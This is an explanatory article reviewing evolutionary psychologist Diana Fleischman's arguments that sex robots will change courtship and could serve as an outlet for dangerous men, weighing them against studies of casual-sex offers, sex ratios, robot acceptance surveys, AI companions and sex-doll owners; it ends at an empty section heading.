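# Diana Fleischman's arguments about sex robots and sexual technology

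## Where Fleischman made her case and the evolutionary theory behind it

A sex robot, or sexbot, is a human-like machine made for sex that, unlike a sex doll, has some movement, speech or artificial intelligence. Much of the academic argument about these machines concerns the ethical questions of whether they objectify women and whether governments should restrict them. Diana Fleischman, an evolutionary psychologist, has instead argued that sex robots will change how men and women court, date and compete for partners. Evolutionary psychologists explain features of the mind as adaptations to problems that human ancestors faced in surviving and reproducing.

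Fleischman earned her doctorate in 2009 at the University of Texas at Austin under David Buss, a leading researcher on human mating. She then studied how women's moods and behaviour change over the menstrual cycle at the University of North Carolina, lectured in psychology at the University of Portsmouth in England from 2011 to 2020, and is now a research assistant professor at the University of New Mexico. Her research deals mainly with disgust, sexuality and hormones. An early paper links the hormone progesterone to avoiding disease, and the press later reported her finding that disgust reduces women's sexual arousal more than fear does.

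In November 2011 Fleischman told Radtke (2013), in *Interview with Diana S. Fleischman*, that much of her work concerned recurring problems that women in particular had faced and that had shaped women's minds. She also called herself a "difference feminist", meaning that she wants equal opportunities for both sexes and thinks their motivations and goals differ. Her argument about robots starts from her view that the sexes differ in these ways.

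Fleischman made the argument outside her laboratory research, first in "Uncanny Vulvas", an essay in *Jacobite* magazine. The title plays on the "uncanny valley", the roboticist Masahiro Mori's name for the unease people feel at figures that look almost human. John Danaher, a legal philosopher who writes about robots and sex, then interviewed her for episode 44 of his podcast. According to the show notes on Podchaser, much of the conversation was based on the essay. Danaher dated Philosophical Disquisitions' *Episode #42* (2018) to 25 July 2018, so the episode with Fleischman came later. Also in July 2018, he posted the abstract of a book chapter in which he argued that the best answer to bad sexbots is to make better ones.

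The University of Portsmouth's press record lists a Daily Star report of 17 November 2020, *Sex robots 'evolving faster than we can keep up with'* (Rivers, 2020), in which Fleischman commented on AI dolls and empathy and called the dolls an "existential risk". On 19 March 2023 Louise Perry, whom Prospect describes as a neo-traditional feminist, released a podcast episode with Fleischman under the same title as the essay.

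Danaher's show notes are the most detailed outline of the case. Their timed headings give the topics and their order but not Fleischman's answers, so her reasoning has to be reconstructed from the theory she relied on. The headings list three arguments: that the rising costs of courtship will drive men to sexbots, that sexbots could serve as treatment for dangerous men, and that all this will affect women's sexual behaviour too. Danaher and Fleischman first spent about 26 minutes discussing evolutionary psychology, which was useful because the first and third arguments depend on a particular claim about men and women being true.

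### The investment theory of sex

The claim comes from a theory labelled "the investment theory of sex" in the show notes. Under this theory, the sex that must invest more in offspring evolves to be choosier about partners, and the other sex evolves to compete for access. The biologist Robert Trivers set it out in 1972. He defined parental investment as anything a parent does for one offspring that raises its chance of surviving and reproducing but reduces what the parent can do for other offspring. This includes providing food, spending time, taking risks and using the parent's own body.

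In humans, the minimum investment needed to have a child is much larger for women than for men. A woman must carry the child for nine months and, for nearly all of human history, also had to breastfeed it. A man only has to have sex once, though many fathers invest far more.

This changes how many children an extra partner is likely to add. Suppose, for illustration, that one night with a new partner leads to a pregnancy one time in thirty. A man who spends one night with each of thirty women would have one additional child on average. A woman who does the same with thirty men can still have only one pregnancy that year, which she could have had with one man. More partners bring her few more children, and she can lose years to a bad choice of partner. Biologists call the slope relating number of mates to number of offspring the Bateman gradient, after the geneticist Angus Bateman, and by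 this reasoning it is steeper for men.

Natural selection then acts on desire. Women who were careful about casual sex would on average have left more surviving descendants than women who were not, and men who took opportunities for sex that required little of them would have left more than men who passed them up. People don't have to calculate any of this, because they inherit appetites and aversions that helped their ancestors reproduce. Reliable contraception is far too recent to have changed those desires much.

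Trivers's theory is about investment in offspring and only indirectly about sex, so biologists can test it in species where males carry or brood the young. In some pipefish and wading birds they do, and the females compete for males. Men who stay and help raise children also invest heavily, so they should be choosy about long-term partners. The large sex difference in choosiness should appear in casual sex, where a man can invest very little.

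The investment theory leads readily to the mating market, a model of dating in which people with different preferences and attractions compete for and choose partners. The "price" in this market is whatever a person has to offer or put up with to get the partner they want, and it need not involve money. If more men than women want casual sex at a given price, women can ask for more, and men must supply it in time, money, effort and the risk of rejection. A machine that offered something like sex without these courtship costs would compete with human partners, and the people facing the highest price would have the most reason to switch. This last step is a reconstruction, but it is hard to see how else the investment theory would lead to the first heading on Danaher's list.

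### Asking strangers for sex

According to the show notes, Danaher and Fleischman discuss studies of people's willingness to have casual sex. The famous studies comparing men and women on this are by the psychologists Russell Clark and Elaine Hatfield, who sent student accomplices across a Florida campus to approach students of the opposite sex. Each accomplice said they had noticed the student around and found them very attractive, then asked the student to do one of three things that evening: go on a date, visit the accomplice's apartment, or have sex.

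About half of each sex agreed to the date, while 75% of men and no women agreed to sex. Clark and Hatfield ran the experiment twice and published both rounds in 1989, and Clark reported a third in 1990. No woman agreed to sex in any of the three. According to Stewart-Williams, in *Who's More Likely to Say Yes to an Offer of Sex*, most men who declined were apologetic and some asked for a rain check, while women were more likely to ask the man what was wrong with him.

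Hatfield later helped build a questionnaire version. In *Gender Differences in Receptivity to Sexual Offers*, Tappé, Bensman and colleagues (2013) showed 90 women and 27 men in Hawaii a composite photograph of a fairly attractive student. They had the participants imagine the same approach and asked how likely they would be to accept each offer. The table shows the participants' averages beside the original percentages.

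| Offer | Original: men who agreed | Original: women who agreed | Questionnaire: men's average (0–10) | Questionnaire: women's average (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 50% | 56% | 5.15 | 3.33 |
| Apartment | 69% | 6% | 4.30 | 0.71 |
| Sex | 75% | 0% | 3.52 | 0.23 |

The gap between the sexes appears with both methods, but the pattern of men's responses differs. In the original study, men became more willing as the offer became more explicit. When asked on paper, they became less willing, though their willingness fell more slowly than women's. The original percentages are also consistent with groups of about sixteen people, in which one woman is 6%, so the exact figures are unreliable.

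In the most recent field test, *Gender differences in receptivity to sexual invitations*, Kunz and Greitemeyer (2024) ran two preregistered experiments with 240 people in total. Men again accepted more readily than women, but acceptance rates were much lower than in earlier tests, and most men and most women turned down whatever they were offered.

Kunz and Greitemeyer also found that the difference between men and women was the same for all three offers, including the date. The investment theory is specifically about casual sex, so an equally wide gap for a date looks at least partly like a general wariness of strange men. They also measured sociosexuality, meaning how open a person is to sex without commitment, and it did not account for the difference. If men say yes because they have a stronger taste for uncommitted sex, that measure should have explained much of the gap. But so few people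 accepted any offer that the test may have been too insensitive to detect the effect.

### Objections to the evidence

Danaher lists several doubts about this research in his headings. One is ecological validity, the question of whether behaviour in a study carries over to ordinary life. The Clark and Hatfield design is better than most on this point, since the people approached did not know that they were in an experiment. But hardly anyone begins a sexual relationship by accepting a blunt proposal from a stranger in daylight, and a woman's refusal of one shows little about her interest in casual sex after an evening's flirting. Hatfield conceded in 2006 that the study had severe limitations, and Tappé and colleagues note that it left open how attractive or menacing the person asking seems, where the encounter happens, and whether any flirtation comes first. When journalists repeated the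 approach under other conditions, they got a different outcome, which researchers attributed to factors such as the setting and the ages of the people involved.

The usual reply is that quite different methods find a sex difference in the same direction. In a survey of 16,288 people in 52 nations, David Schmitt and colleagues found that men in every country wanted more sexual partners than women did. Men may exaggerate in self-reports and women may understate, but these problems are different from those of awkwardly propositioning people on a campus.

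The notes also mention the replication crisis, the discovery over the past fifteen years or so that many well-known findings in psychology could not be reproduced when other researchers repeated the studies. The defence is strong on this point. Stewart-Williams counts the sex difference in response to strangers' propositions among the most replicable findings in psychology, and the 2024 experiments support that claim. Replication shows that the difference is real, but not where it comes from.

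Rival explanations of the Clark and Hatfield results are the most serious problem for Fleischman's premise. Terri Conley, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, had people rate men and women who made the Clark and Hatfield proposal. Both sexes judged the women who proposed to be more intelligent, more successful and better in bed than the men, so the men and women in the original study did not receive equivalent offers. According to The University Record, Conley found that the gender difference disappears when women face no stigma for accepting and expect a great sexual experience. Research on bisexual people also supports this explanation, because it separates the sex of the person asked from the sex of the person asking. Bisexual men and women were equally likely to have accepted actual offers of casual sex from women.

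Danger is another possible explanation. In the Hawaiian questionnaire, women gave reasons such as "creepy" and "stalkerish", while men rarely mentioned danger and complained that the woman was not attractive enough or too forward. In Germany, Andreas Baranowski and Heiko Hecht examined setting and perceived risk directly in *Gender differences and similarities in receptivity to sexual invitations* (2015). Their first experiment repeated the approach around a campus and at a party with 162 men and 119 women, and only one woman agreed to sex. Refinery29 (2015) reported that, across both of their experiments, men and women show very similar levels of interest once social pressure is removed.

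Evolutionary psychologists have disputed the conclusion that evolved sex differences are negligible, and some evidence supports them. In *Comparing Gender Differences in Willingness to Accept Same- and Other-Sex Dyadic*, a 2025 questionnaire study, men's average willingness was 5.28 and women's was 3.24, a gap of slightly more than one standard deviation, even though an imagined offer carries no physical danger. Some of the offers involved more than two people, so the comparison with Clark and Hatfield is loose. Evolutionary psychologists can also argue that selection would have made women cautious through exactly these feelings, fear of strange men and low expectations of a one-night stand. That may be right, but it makes the investment theory harder to test, because a woman's refusal then fits both accounts equally well.

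The choice between these accounts matters for sex robots because they predict different customers. A robot cannot assault its owner as a strange man might, its makers can design it to be good at sex, and using it need not lead to gossip. If danger, stigma and bad sex are what hold women back, robots should appeal to women as well as men. The customers should be mostly men only if women have less appetite for sex without commitment in the first place. The stranger studies cannot settle this, because sex with a human stranger combines the lack of commitment with danger, stigma and the risk of bad sex.

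Danaher and Fleischman also discussed ethical criticisms of evolutionary psychology, which commonly include the charge that talk of evolved differences excuses inequality. Fleischman had answered a similar charge in 2011, when she told Radtke that institutions will not adapt to what most women want if people keep insisting that women want the same things as men. Her argument concerns the consequences of denying such differences and does not show that they evolved.

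### Mismatch and the machines themselves

The investment theory explains why men might want what a robot offers, but not why anyone would respond sexually to a machine that cannot produce children. For that, Fleischman needs a second idea, evolutionary mismatch, in which a trait that worked in ancestral conditions misfires in new ones. For example, a taste for sugar helped people who lived on wild fruit but harms people who live near a supermarket. Sexual desire similarly responds to cues such as a face, a body shape or a voice, which for almost all of human history came only from other people. Pornography already shows that these cues work without a partner present. Fleischman makes a mismatch claim in Rivers when she says that sex robots are evolving "much faster than our minds can evolve to contend with them".

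The claim is surely correct about speed, since designers can change a product in months and natural selection needs many generations. It is harder to say whether the machines supply the cues well enough. Her own title hints at this difficulty, because a figure in the uncanny valley puts people off.

*Care Robots with Sexual Assistance Functions* (2020) reports that only a few sex robots were on the market around the time of these discussions, all with limited mobility. It adds that scholars had written much more about these robots than about sex dolls, which were far more common. TrueCompanion said that Roxxxy, the best-known model, could listen, talk and respond to touch. Some people doubted that it existed as a product, and the company's website was offline by 2020. The brothels in Germany, Spain, Russia and Switzerland that advertised artificial partners were using dolls. Companies such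 as Abyss Creations and Realbotix also sold dolls, and the line between a doll and a robot was already blurred.

That description was written before fluent chatbots became publicly available in late 2022, so it is out of date on speech and a weak guide to what a buyer could get in 2025 or 2026. People can now have conversations without a robot by using AI companions, which are chatbots or avatars for friendship, romance or erotic talk. These companions usually have no body, so they provide voice and attention but not touch.

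## Whether sex robots would draw men away from dating and change women's behaviour

Fleischman first argues that the rising costs of courtship will drive men to sexbots. This would follow if men accept those costs largely for sex, the costs are in fact rising, and a robot gives men enough of what they seek from courtship at a lower cost. Some men would then court women less or stop altogether.

There is reasonable evidence for the first premise. Lim, Yong and Tan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Fundamental Motives, and Evolutionary Mismatch*, review experiments in which men in a mating frame of mind became more willing to spend on luxury goods and to act in ways that signal dominance, heroism or charity. They attribute this to women's interest in status and resources. So a man who no longer needed to impress women might save a lot of money and effort. But status also brings men resources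 and allies, as Lim and colleagues point out, so he would still have reasons to pursue it.

The second premise matters less than the heading suggests, because a man choosing between courtship and a robot compares the money and effort each requires. The argument works just as well if robots get cheaper and better while dating stays as hard as it is now.

The argument depends most on the third premise. The Hustle's *What will sex robots do to society?*, a newsletter item from November 2020, quotes Fleischman on "counterfeit or 'fake' fitness", which delivers "the cues of status and sexual popularity". In biology, fitness means reproductive success. She most likely means that a man whose robot always welcomes him feels wanted, as he would if his courting had worked, and so has less reason to keep trying. The robot would then give him more than easy sex. The effect could also be the opposite,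 since a man who feels attractive may be bolder with women.

Kate Devlin, who wrote *Turned On*, a book about sex robots, thinks most fears of robots or AI replacing human relationships are overblown. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's summary of a podcast interview with her, even moving and storing a robot is a challenge.

Danaher has doubted that robots would displace people even in prostitution, where they seem to compete most directly. In *Sex Work, Technological Unemployment and the Basic Income Guarantee*, Danaher (2014) examined the claim that sex robots will put prostitutes out of work, as industrial robots did to many factory workers. In Motherboard's *how prostitution will survive the rise of the sexbots*, he argued that they might not, because most people would choose sex with a human and because automation elsewhere might push more people into sex work. He did not fully endorse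 this view but thought it might be more plausible than displacement.

Fleischman's argument concerns men who cannot easily get the partners they prefer, so a general preference for humans over robots weakens it less than it seems to. A man may much prefer a girlfriend and still settle for a robot after two years of failed dates.

### Could the same be true for women?

Danaher and Fleischman spent about nine minutes discussing two challenges he raised to the argument. The answers below are reconstructions of replies her theory allows.

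He first asked whether something similar could be true for women. The episode description mentions the romance novels of the British publisher Mills & Boon, which would be relevant here. The evolutionary psychologists Catherine Salmon and Donald Symons have argued that romance fiction is to women roughly what pornography is to men. Pornography shows sex without courtship, while a romance novel is mostly about courtship, in which an impressive man who could have his pick of women slowly commits himself to one. If Salmon and Symons are right, each genre supplies the cues that one sex's evolved desires respond to most strongly, and neither requires a partner.

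By this reasoning, a different kind of machine could tempt women too. It would court its owner by listening, remembering what she had told it and seeming devoted to her, and it might not need a body. This argument keeps the sex difference Fleischman starts from but drops the idea that only men would leave dating. Still, millions of women have read romance novels while also dating and marrying, so a good imitation of courtship does not have to replace the real thing.

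Danaher's second question was whether the burdens of courtship aren't much greater for women. In one sense they plainly are, because women risk pregnancy and assault. Lim and colleagues add that women put effort and money into their appearance to attract men. A robot would spare women the risks of pregnancy and assault, so they should have more to gain from one than men do.

Fleischman's best reply would be that making sex easier and safer only matters to people who want the kind of sex on offer, and sex with a machine doesn't help a woman find a committed partner. This reply depends on women wanting uncommitted sex less than men do, which the studies of strangers' propositions could not establish. Vibrators are a partial test, since they already give women sexual pleasure without pregnancy or danger, and many women who own one still date. This is also a reason to be cautious about predicting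 that men will give up dating for a more elaborate device.

### How the change would reach women

*The economics of sex robots* (2020), a blog post by an economics teacher, quotes at length a post in which Fleischman argues that sex robots would change women's behaviour. She says the robots will "emulate an increase in the ratio of women to men". In her view, women compete for men by offering casual sex when women outnumber men, and men compete by offering long-term commitment when men outnumber women. She therefore expects women to respond to robots by "requiring less courtship and commitment in exchange for sex".

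Fleischman says the long-term effects are unclear, but that women may have to make courtship costs "both low and transparent" to compete. She also says new technology might let women combine their genes with one another's, which would make men redundant.

The economics teacher reaches a similar prediction through a search model, which economists use to explain wages. When an employer and a worker find each other, both are better off than if they kept looking, and they bargain over how to divide the gain. Whoever has the better alternative can bargain for a larger share. In dating, a robot improves the man's alternative, so he can ask for more and offer less. The teacher rejects Fleischman's idea about combining genes, arguing that she confuses sex for reproduction with sex for pleasure, and concludes that women need sex robots of their own to restore their bargaining power.

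The search model adds bargaining to Fleischman's version. If robots act like extra women, their effect seems to depend on how many men leave the dating market. With bargaining, robots can have an effect even if no men leave, as long as men can credibly say that they could.

### An example with 100 men and 100 women

Fleischman's comparison with sex ratios treats the men who leave dating as interchangeable. The following example, which is not hers, shows why that matters.

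Suppose 100 men and 100 women are looking for partners, and all the women want a relationship. There are 20 men whom no woman would accept on any terms. Another 20 are acceptable but want only casual sex. The other 60 are acceptable and want a relationship, including the 20 whom most of the women like best. Now suppose 20 of the 100 men stop dating and use sex robots instead.

| Who leaves | Men left in total | Acceptable men left | Acceptable men left who want a relationship |
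|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| The 20 with no prospects | 80 | 60 + 20 = 80 | 60 |
| The 20 most sought after | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| The 20 who want only casual sex | 80 | 60 | 60 |

The last three rows each have 80 men for 100 women, but the women's situations are quite different. If the men with no prospects leave, the women lose nobody they would have chosen, and perhaps get fewer unwelcome messages. If the most sought-after men leave, 100 women compete for 40 men instead of 60. Some women may then settle for less commitment, as Fleischman predicts, and others may prefer to stay single.

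If the men who want only casual sex leave, the prediction reverses. Women looking for a relationship have as many possible partners as before, and fewer men around them are holding out for sex without one. The women should be able to ask for more courtship. (Any woman who wanted casual sex would lose out, but the example contains none.)

Fleischman's two arguments are in tension. The first is that men turn to robots because courtship is so demanding. It is most demanding for men whom women keep turning down and for men who want casual sex with women who don't. The most sought-after men get dates easily, so they have the least reason to buy a robot. If the first argument is right, the men who leave dating will mostly be those whose absence leaves women unaffected or better off, but the second argument holds only if popular men leave.

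Under the search model, Fleischman's argument could still hold in a narrow case. Moderately popular men might keep dating but become less willing to commit, because a robot is a tolerable alternative. Whether this happens depends on how many such men there are and how good they think the robot is.

### What happens when men really are scarce

To support her prediction, Fleischman says that on university campuses with a higher proportion of women, women have more casual sex and fewer are virgins. The sociologists Jeremy Uecker and Mark Regnerus reported much the same among American students in 2010, and found that women on such campuses also went on fewer traditional dates. But campuses differ in many other ways that could affect these results, including religion and the kind of student they attract.

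Schacht and Borgerhoff Mulder (2015), in *Sex ratio effects on reproductive strategies in humans*, avoided some of these problems by comparing eight communities of one people, the Makushi of southern Guyana. Makushi men leave home for mining, ranching and logging, and women leave for shop and domestic work in towns, so the sex ratio varied between communities, from 93 to 143 men per 100 women. Most people marry within their village, so the local ratio matters. The researchers gave 300 people a questionnaire about sociosexuality.

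Schacht and Borgerhoff Mulder found that men were more open to uncommitted sex in villages with relatively few men than in villages with many, but they detected no effect on women. This seems to fit Fleischman's argument that men become more demanding when they are scarce, but not her argument that women then become keener on casual sex.

Her prediction could still be right despite that result. A woman may agree to less commitment than she wants because she has few alternatives, and a questionnaire about willingness could fail to detect this. The estimate for women was also too imprecise to rule out a modest effect in either direction, and only one of the eight villages had more women than men.

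Another result from Guyana fits poorly with Fleischman's first argument. Under that argument, men facing stiff competition for women would look for an easier substitute. But where men were plentiful, men and women were about equally open to uncommitted sex, apparently because the men had responded to the competition by wanting more commitment, or at least saying they did. These men had no access to sex robots, so the study cannot show whether they would have preferred robots to commitment.

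*Sex differences in human mate preferences vary across sex ratios*, from 2021, calls research on sex ratio and human mating "surprisingly narrow" compared with the work on other animals. None of the human research shows that a machine has the same effect as an additional woman. A surplus of women gives men more possible girlfriends, wives and mothers of their children, while a sex robot substitutes for only part of what those women offer.

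### Who says they would use a sex robot

The best-known early survey is in Scheutz and Arnold's *Are We Ready for Sex Robots?* (2016). They recruited 57 men and 43 women in the United States through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Forty of the men (70%) and 16 of the women (37%) said they would use a sex robot. A larger share of men said yes, as Fleischman expects, but so did more than a third of the women. Scheutz and Arnold showed no pictures and did not define sex, so participants could imagine any machine they liked.

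Other answers in the survey are evidence against treating robots as extra women. On a seven-point scale from masturbation to sex, participants placed intercourse with a robot at 3.16 on average, slightly nearer to masturbation. They gave a similar answer when the choice was between a vibrator and a human, and men and women did not differ significantly on either question. Of the 15 possible uses Scheutz and Arnold listed, participants thought it most appropriate to use a robot instead of a prostitute. If people did use robots this way, sex workers would be the first to face competition, and ordinary dating might change much less.

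Later research mostly confirms the difference between the sexes but raises doubts about its cause. In the 2020 experiment in *Friends, Lovers or Nothing*, people imagined themselves and their partners with a robot made either for sex or for platonic love. Women were less accepting of the sex robot than of the platonic one, while men felt much the same about both, according to *Human–Robot Intimacy*, a 2024 review. The review identifies gender as the main predictor of acceptance. It also cites data suggesting that women would be more interested in robots designed for them.

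Current products are weak evidence of what women would buy, because manufacturers clearly have men in mind. One doll maker mentioned in The Hustle said that under 5% of its products were male. That could be because women have little interest in sex dolls or because the dolls on sale don't offer what women want, and some buyers of male dolls are presumably men.

Acceptance also varies widely between surveys. *Design, Use, and Effects of Sex Dolls and Sex Robots*, a 2020 review, reports 16% in a sample of 380 Indonesians and 9% (three people) in a sample of 32 Malaysians. Both were small convenience samples, so the results can't be generalised to either country.

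The same review has more useful evidence on why people might want a robot. In two studies, sexual and relationship satisfaction did not predict acceptance. If failure in dating were the main reason for wanting a robot, dissatisfied people should have been more accepting. But shyness did predict acceptance, and shy people probably find courtship harder and rejection more painful. The evidence is therefore mixed for the argument that robots appeal to people because courtship is hard, and it comes entirely from people imagining a purchase. When the review appeared, nobody had published a study of people who owned sex robots.

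### AI companions as a test

Far more people have used AI companions than sex robots, so companions are a better test of whether machines replace human partners. Brian Willoughby and colleagues at Brigham Young University surveyed American adults for a 2025 report, and 31% of young men and 23% of young women said they had chatted with an AI meant to simulate a romantic partner. This gap is much smaller than the one Scheutz and Arnold found for robots, as one would expect from the comparison with romance novels. But people who have tried such a chatbot may still be dating.

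If a survey taken at one time found that companion users go on fewer dates, it could not show why. Talking to a machine may make people lose interest in dating, people who already struggle to find a partner may be more likely to try one, or shyness may cause both.

Experiments can show cause and effect, but only for whatever the researchers assign at random. In a four-week trial published in 2025, Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or voice and to have different kinds of conversation with it. People who used it more each day reported more loneliness and less socialising with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so this finding is only a correlation, and lonelier people may have used it more. A direct test would randomly select half of a group of single people to have access to an AI romantic companion for about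 six months, then count how many dates each half went on.

Even a clear result from such a test would apply only partly to robots. A chatbot is cheap and private and fits on a phone, whereas a robot is a large object that someone has to buy and store. If chatbot users did date less, that would suggest that a machine's attention and affection can compete with a partner's. But Fleischman's argument about men also requires that sex with a machine can compete with sex with a partner, which a study of chatbots can't test because chatbots have no bodies.

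## Whether sex robots would reduce harm or make it worse

Fleischman's remaining argument from 2018 is that sex robots could treat dangerous men. She and Danaher discussed it for about twelve minutes, according to the timings on Podchaser, and spent nearly nine of them on his objections. One objection was that robots might "embolden rather than satiate" these men, so she presumably meant a treatment that works at least partly by satisfying a desire. This is the outlet claim, that sex with a robot would make a dangerous person do less harm to people. The opposing emboldening claim is that using a robot would strengthen harmful desires or make a person more likely to act on them.

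In *Sex Lex Machina*, Suk Gersen (2019) considers both that sex robots could reduce harm and that they could make it worse, and concludes that nobody yet knows how relationships with robots will affect relationships with people. Fleischman's replies to Danaher below are again reconstructions.

### Stigma for other users

Danaher first asked whether giving sex robots to dangerous men would stigmatise other people who use them. If doctors or courts did this, neighbours might suspect anyone who had a robot. How fair that suspicion would be depends on how many other people own robots. Suppose 10 men in 1,000 are dangerous and five of them have a robot. If 99 of the other 990 men also have one, about 5% of owners are dangerous. If only one of the 990 has one, about 83% of owners are dangerous.

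Fleischman predicts in her first argument that many ordinary men will buy robots, so she could reply that the stigma would fade as sales grew. But the stigma would be worst at the start, when a treatment programme would most need volunteers.

Danaher had dismissed stigma as an ethical objection in a 2013 post carried by IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics. He argued that whether users deserve stigma depends on whether they are doing something wrong, so stigma can't itself show that they are. His argument holds for a man deciding whether to use a robot, but a treatment programme would impose the stigma on people who had no part in it, and its designers should count that as a harm.

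### Whether robots would satiate or embolden

Harper, Lievesley and Wanless (2022), in *Exploring the psychological characteristics and risk-related cognitions of individuals*, describe three possibilities for how sex dolls might affect the risk of sexual aggression. Dolls could lower the risk if a man inclined to assault people uses a doll instead. They could raise it if having sex on demand makes him feel entitled to sex. Or they could meet sexual and emotional needs without changing the risk.

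A sex robot might leave a man less frustrated at first but more interested in coercion a year later. Harper and colleagues draw on psychologist Michael Seto's model, which separates motives for sexual offending, such as an interest in coercive sex, from facilitators that make a person act on those motives, such as drunkenness or an antisocial personality. A robot could relieve a motive while strengthening a facilitator, such as the belief that women owe men sex.

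Researchers on both sides take much of their evidence from studies of pornography. Harper and colleagues cite reviews showing that sexual violence fell in many Western countries as pornography use rose. This counts against a large emboldening effect, although much else changed in those countries over the same period. They also cite a 2009 study in which pornography use was associated with deviant sexual behaviour only among people who scored high on psychopathy. This is a problem for the outlet claim, because something harmless to most users could still be harmful to the few whom Fleischman wants to treat.

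The claim also seems to assume that dangerous men offend because they lack sex. Martin Lalumière and colleagues tested this idea in 1996 and found that sexually coercive young men reported more sexual partners than other young men. If these men already have plenty of sex, a robot would have to reduce offending in some other way, perhaps by offering acts that their partners refuse.

### Incels and Rob Brooks

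Sex robots have a more obvious use as an outlet for men without partners. In April 2018, a few months before the podcast, a man drove a van into a crowd in Toronto, and journalists connected the attack with incels, men who define themselves by unwanted celibacy. VRROOM's *The Incels And The Sex Robots Revolution* (2018), a repost of a Vox article, describes the debate that followed. The economist Robin Hanson wrote that people with little access to sex might suffer as much as people with low incomes and might lobby for redistribution, and that sexbots or prostitutes might satisfy some of them. Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, then predicted that society would eventually use commerce and technology to address incels' unhappiness. Douthat thought this would be the outcome of a broken culture, though some critics took his prediction as a recommendation.

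Devlin doubted that robots would help. In Interview's *Will Sex Robots Cure The ‘Incel’ Phenomenon?*, she said that many men on incel forums would be content with a robot woman they completely controlled. She concluded that they want to control women and would go on hating them. Her first conclusion seems right, but the same posts could support the claim that robots would provide an outlet, since a man who is content to control a machine might leave women alone. Forum posts are poor evidence of whether he would.

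Rob Brooks, an evolutionary biologist at the University of New South Wales, starts from a theory close to Fleischman's. His 2021 book *Artificial Intimacy* covers virtual friends, matchmaking algorithms and what he calls digital lovers. According to LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2021), the key feature of digital lovers is that each user can customise them. The chapter "A Fembot army to disarm the InCel insurrection" follows one called "Make war not love". The titles suggest a familiar evolutionary argument that men who cannot find partners are prone to violence and that machines might pacify them.

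Some evidence supports the first part of that argument. Lena Edlund and colleagues found that in Chinese provinces a 1% rise in the ratio of young men to young women was associated with about 3% more crime. But marriage also gives a man in-laws, perhaps children, and a household he could lose by going to prison. A sex robot provides none of these, so it may not have the calming effect of marriage.

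In 2023, William Costello and David Buss, who supervised Fleischman's doctorate, asked why incels commit so little violence. They tentatively suggested that pornography, video games and online life sedate men who would otherwise compete for status and partners. If they are right, these cheaper products may already have brought much of the reduction in violence, and sex robots would add less than their supporters hope.

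Artificial intimacy, Brooks's broader subject, may suit incels better than sex robots do, because many of them also lack friendship and affection. In *Why Are People Falling In Love With Robots?*, a podcast episode with Brooks, Williamson raised both the question of whether artificial intimacy is better than none and the worry that people will retreat from the real world. A lonely man could be better off with a machine than with nobody, but worse off than if he had kept looking for a person.

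### Studies of doll owners

Few people own sex robots, so researchers have studied sex doll owners instead. Harper and colleagues compared 158 men who owned dolls with 135 who did not. The men imagined themselves as the perpetrator in written scenarios of rape, sexual assault and harassment, then rated how aroused they would be, how much they would enjoy it and whether they would do the same.

Harper and colleagues report in their abstract that the owners scored lower on this measure of proclivity for sexual aggression, but their simple comparison of the two groups showed no difference. The lower score seems to come from a further analysis that adjusted for the men's other traits.

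The adjustment matters because owners were more likely to see women as sex objects and as unknowable, and they reported more sexual entitlement. Adjusting for these beliefs compares owners with non-owners whose views of women are just as bad. This comparison is fair and gives the outlet claim some support if dolls don't affect the beliefs, but if dolls encourage them, the adjustment removes the harm that critics predict. PsyPost's *Owners of sex dolls are less prone to sexual aggression* quotes the researchers, who saw "a potential protective quality to doll ownership" in the combination of worse beliefs and no higher risk. This reading is possible, but a single survey can't establish it.

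The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to dolls. Harper and colleagues recruited the owners through online forums, with an advertisement about testing society's beliefs on doll ownership, so the owners had a reason to appear harmless. The non-owners came from a paid survey panel. More than half of the owners were single, compared with a third of the non-owners.

Harper and Lievesley (2022), in *Exploring the Ownership of Child-Like Sex Dolls*, come closer to testing the outlet claim because they studied people at higher risk of offending. They compared 85 men who owned child-like dolls with 120 men who were attracted to children and owned no doll. On a seven-point scale of interest in abuse, owners averaged 2.14 and non-owners 3.00. The owners' lower average fits the outlet claim, but only 79 of the 205 men answered the scale's questions.

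The men's reports of their own behavior do not show the same difference. Among those who answered, 15 of 74 owners and 16 of 102 non-owners said that as adults they had had sexual contact with someone under 16, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Some of the owners may have offended before they had a doll, so this does not refute the outlet claim either. When Harper and Lievesley asked owners about their other reasons for having a doll, only one of the 85 mentioned preventing offending.

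According to Dolan (2022), in *Researchers “astonished” by the number of individuals who consider sex dolls*, another study of 217 doll owners found that those who attributed more human characteristics to their dolls tended to be more hostile to women. This is more worrying for anyone hoping to build better machines, because robots that talk and respond would presumably encourage owners to see them as human. But men who already resent women may prefer to treat a doll as a partner, and the study doesn't show whether this or an effect of the doll explains the result.

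*Child-like sex dolls*, a review of the research, reports that doll users say they have masturbated less and watched less pornography since they began using dolls. This gives some support to the idea that dolls replace other solitary outlets, but it does not show that they replace assaults. *A methodological reckoning for the empirical study of sex doll* adds that most samples of owners come from the same kind of forum. A study that followed men from before they bought a doll would at least show whether their attitudes changed afterwards.

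### The Futurama argument

Danaher next asked whether someone could reverse the logic of the treatment argument, and gave as an example the "Futurama argument", which he had set out in the 2013 post. In an episode of the cartoon *Futurama*, a man falls in love with a robot with the personality and image of the actress Lucy Liu. His friends warn him by showing him an old public health film, "Don't Date Robots", in which people create art, science and sport mainly to win partners and give these up once they can download one. Danaher put this as two premises, that civilisation will collapse if people lose the motivation to find a willing human partner and that robot partners will remove that motivation. He called the argument silly and hyperbolic, but part of him thought it might have some merit.

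Flipping the outlet claim probably means the following. If frustrated desire drives some men to do harm and a robot relieves it, the same relief should weaken whatever good things the desire drives other men to do. The evolutionary psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa had made a similar connection in 2003, using the biographies of 280 scientists. He argued that crime and scientific achievement both peak in young men because both are ways of competing for mates, and that both decline after marriage. (Scientists who marry are also getting older and may have less time to work.)

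Fleischman could answer that only dangerous men would receive the treatment, but this fits badly with her first argument, in which ordinary men turn to robots too. A better answer would be to reject the premise that civilisation depends so heavily on courtship. People also work for money, status and interest in the work itself, and plenty keep working hard after finding a partner. Robots could reduce men's ambition somewhat without causing civilisation to collapse.

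### Whether a second-best solution is good enough

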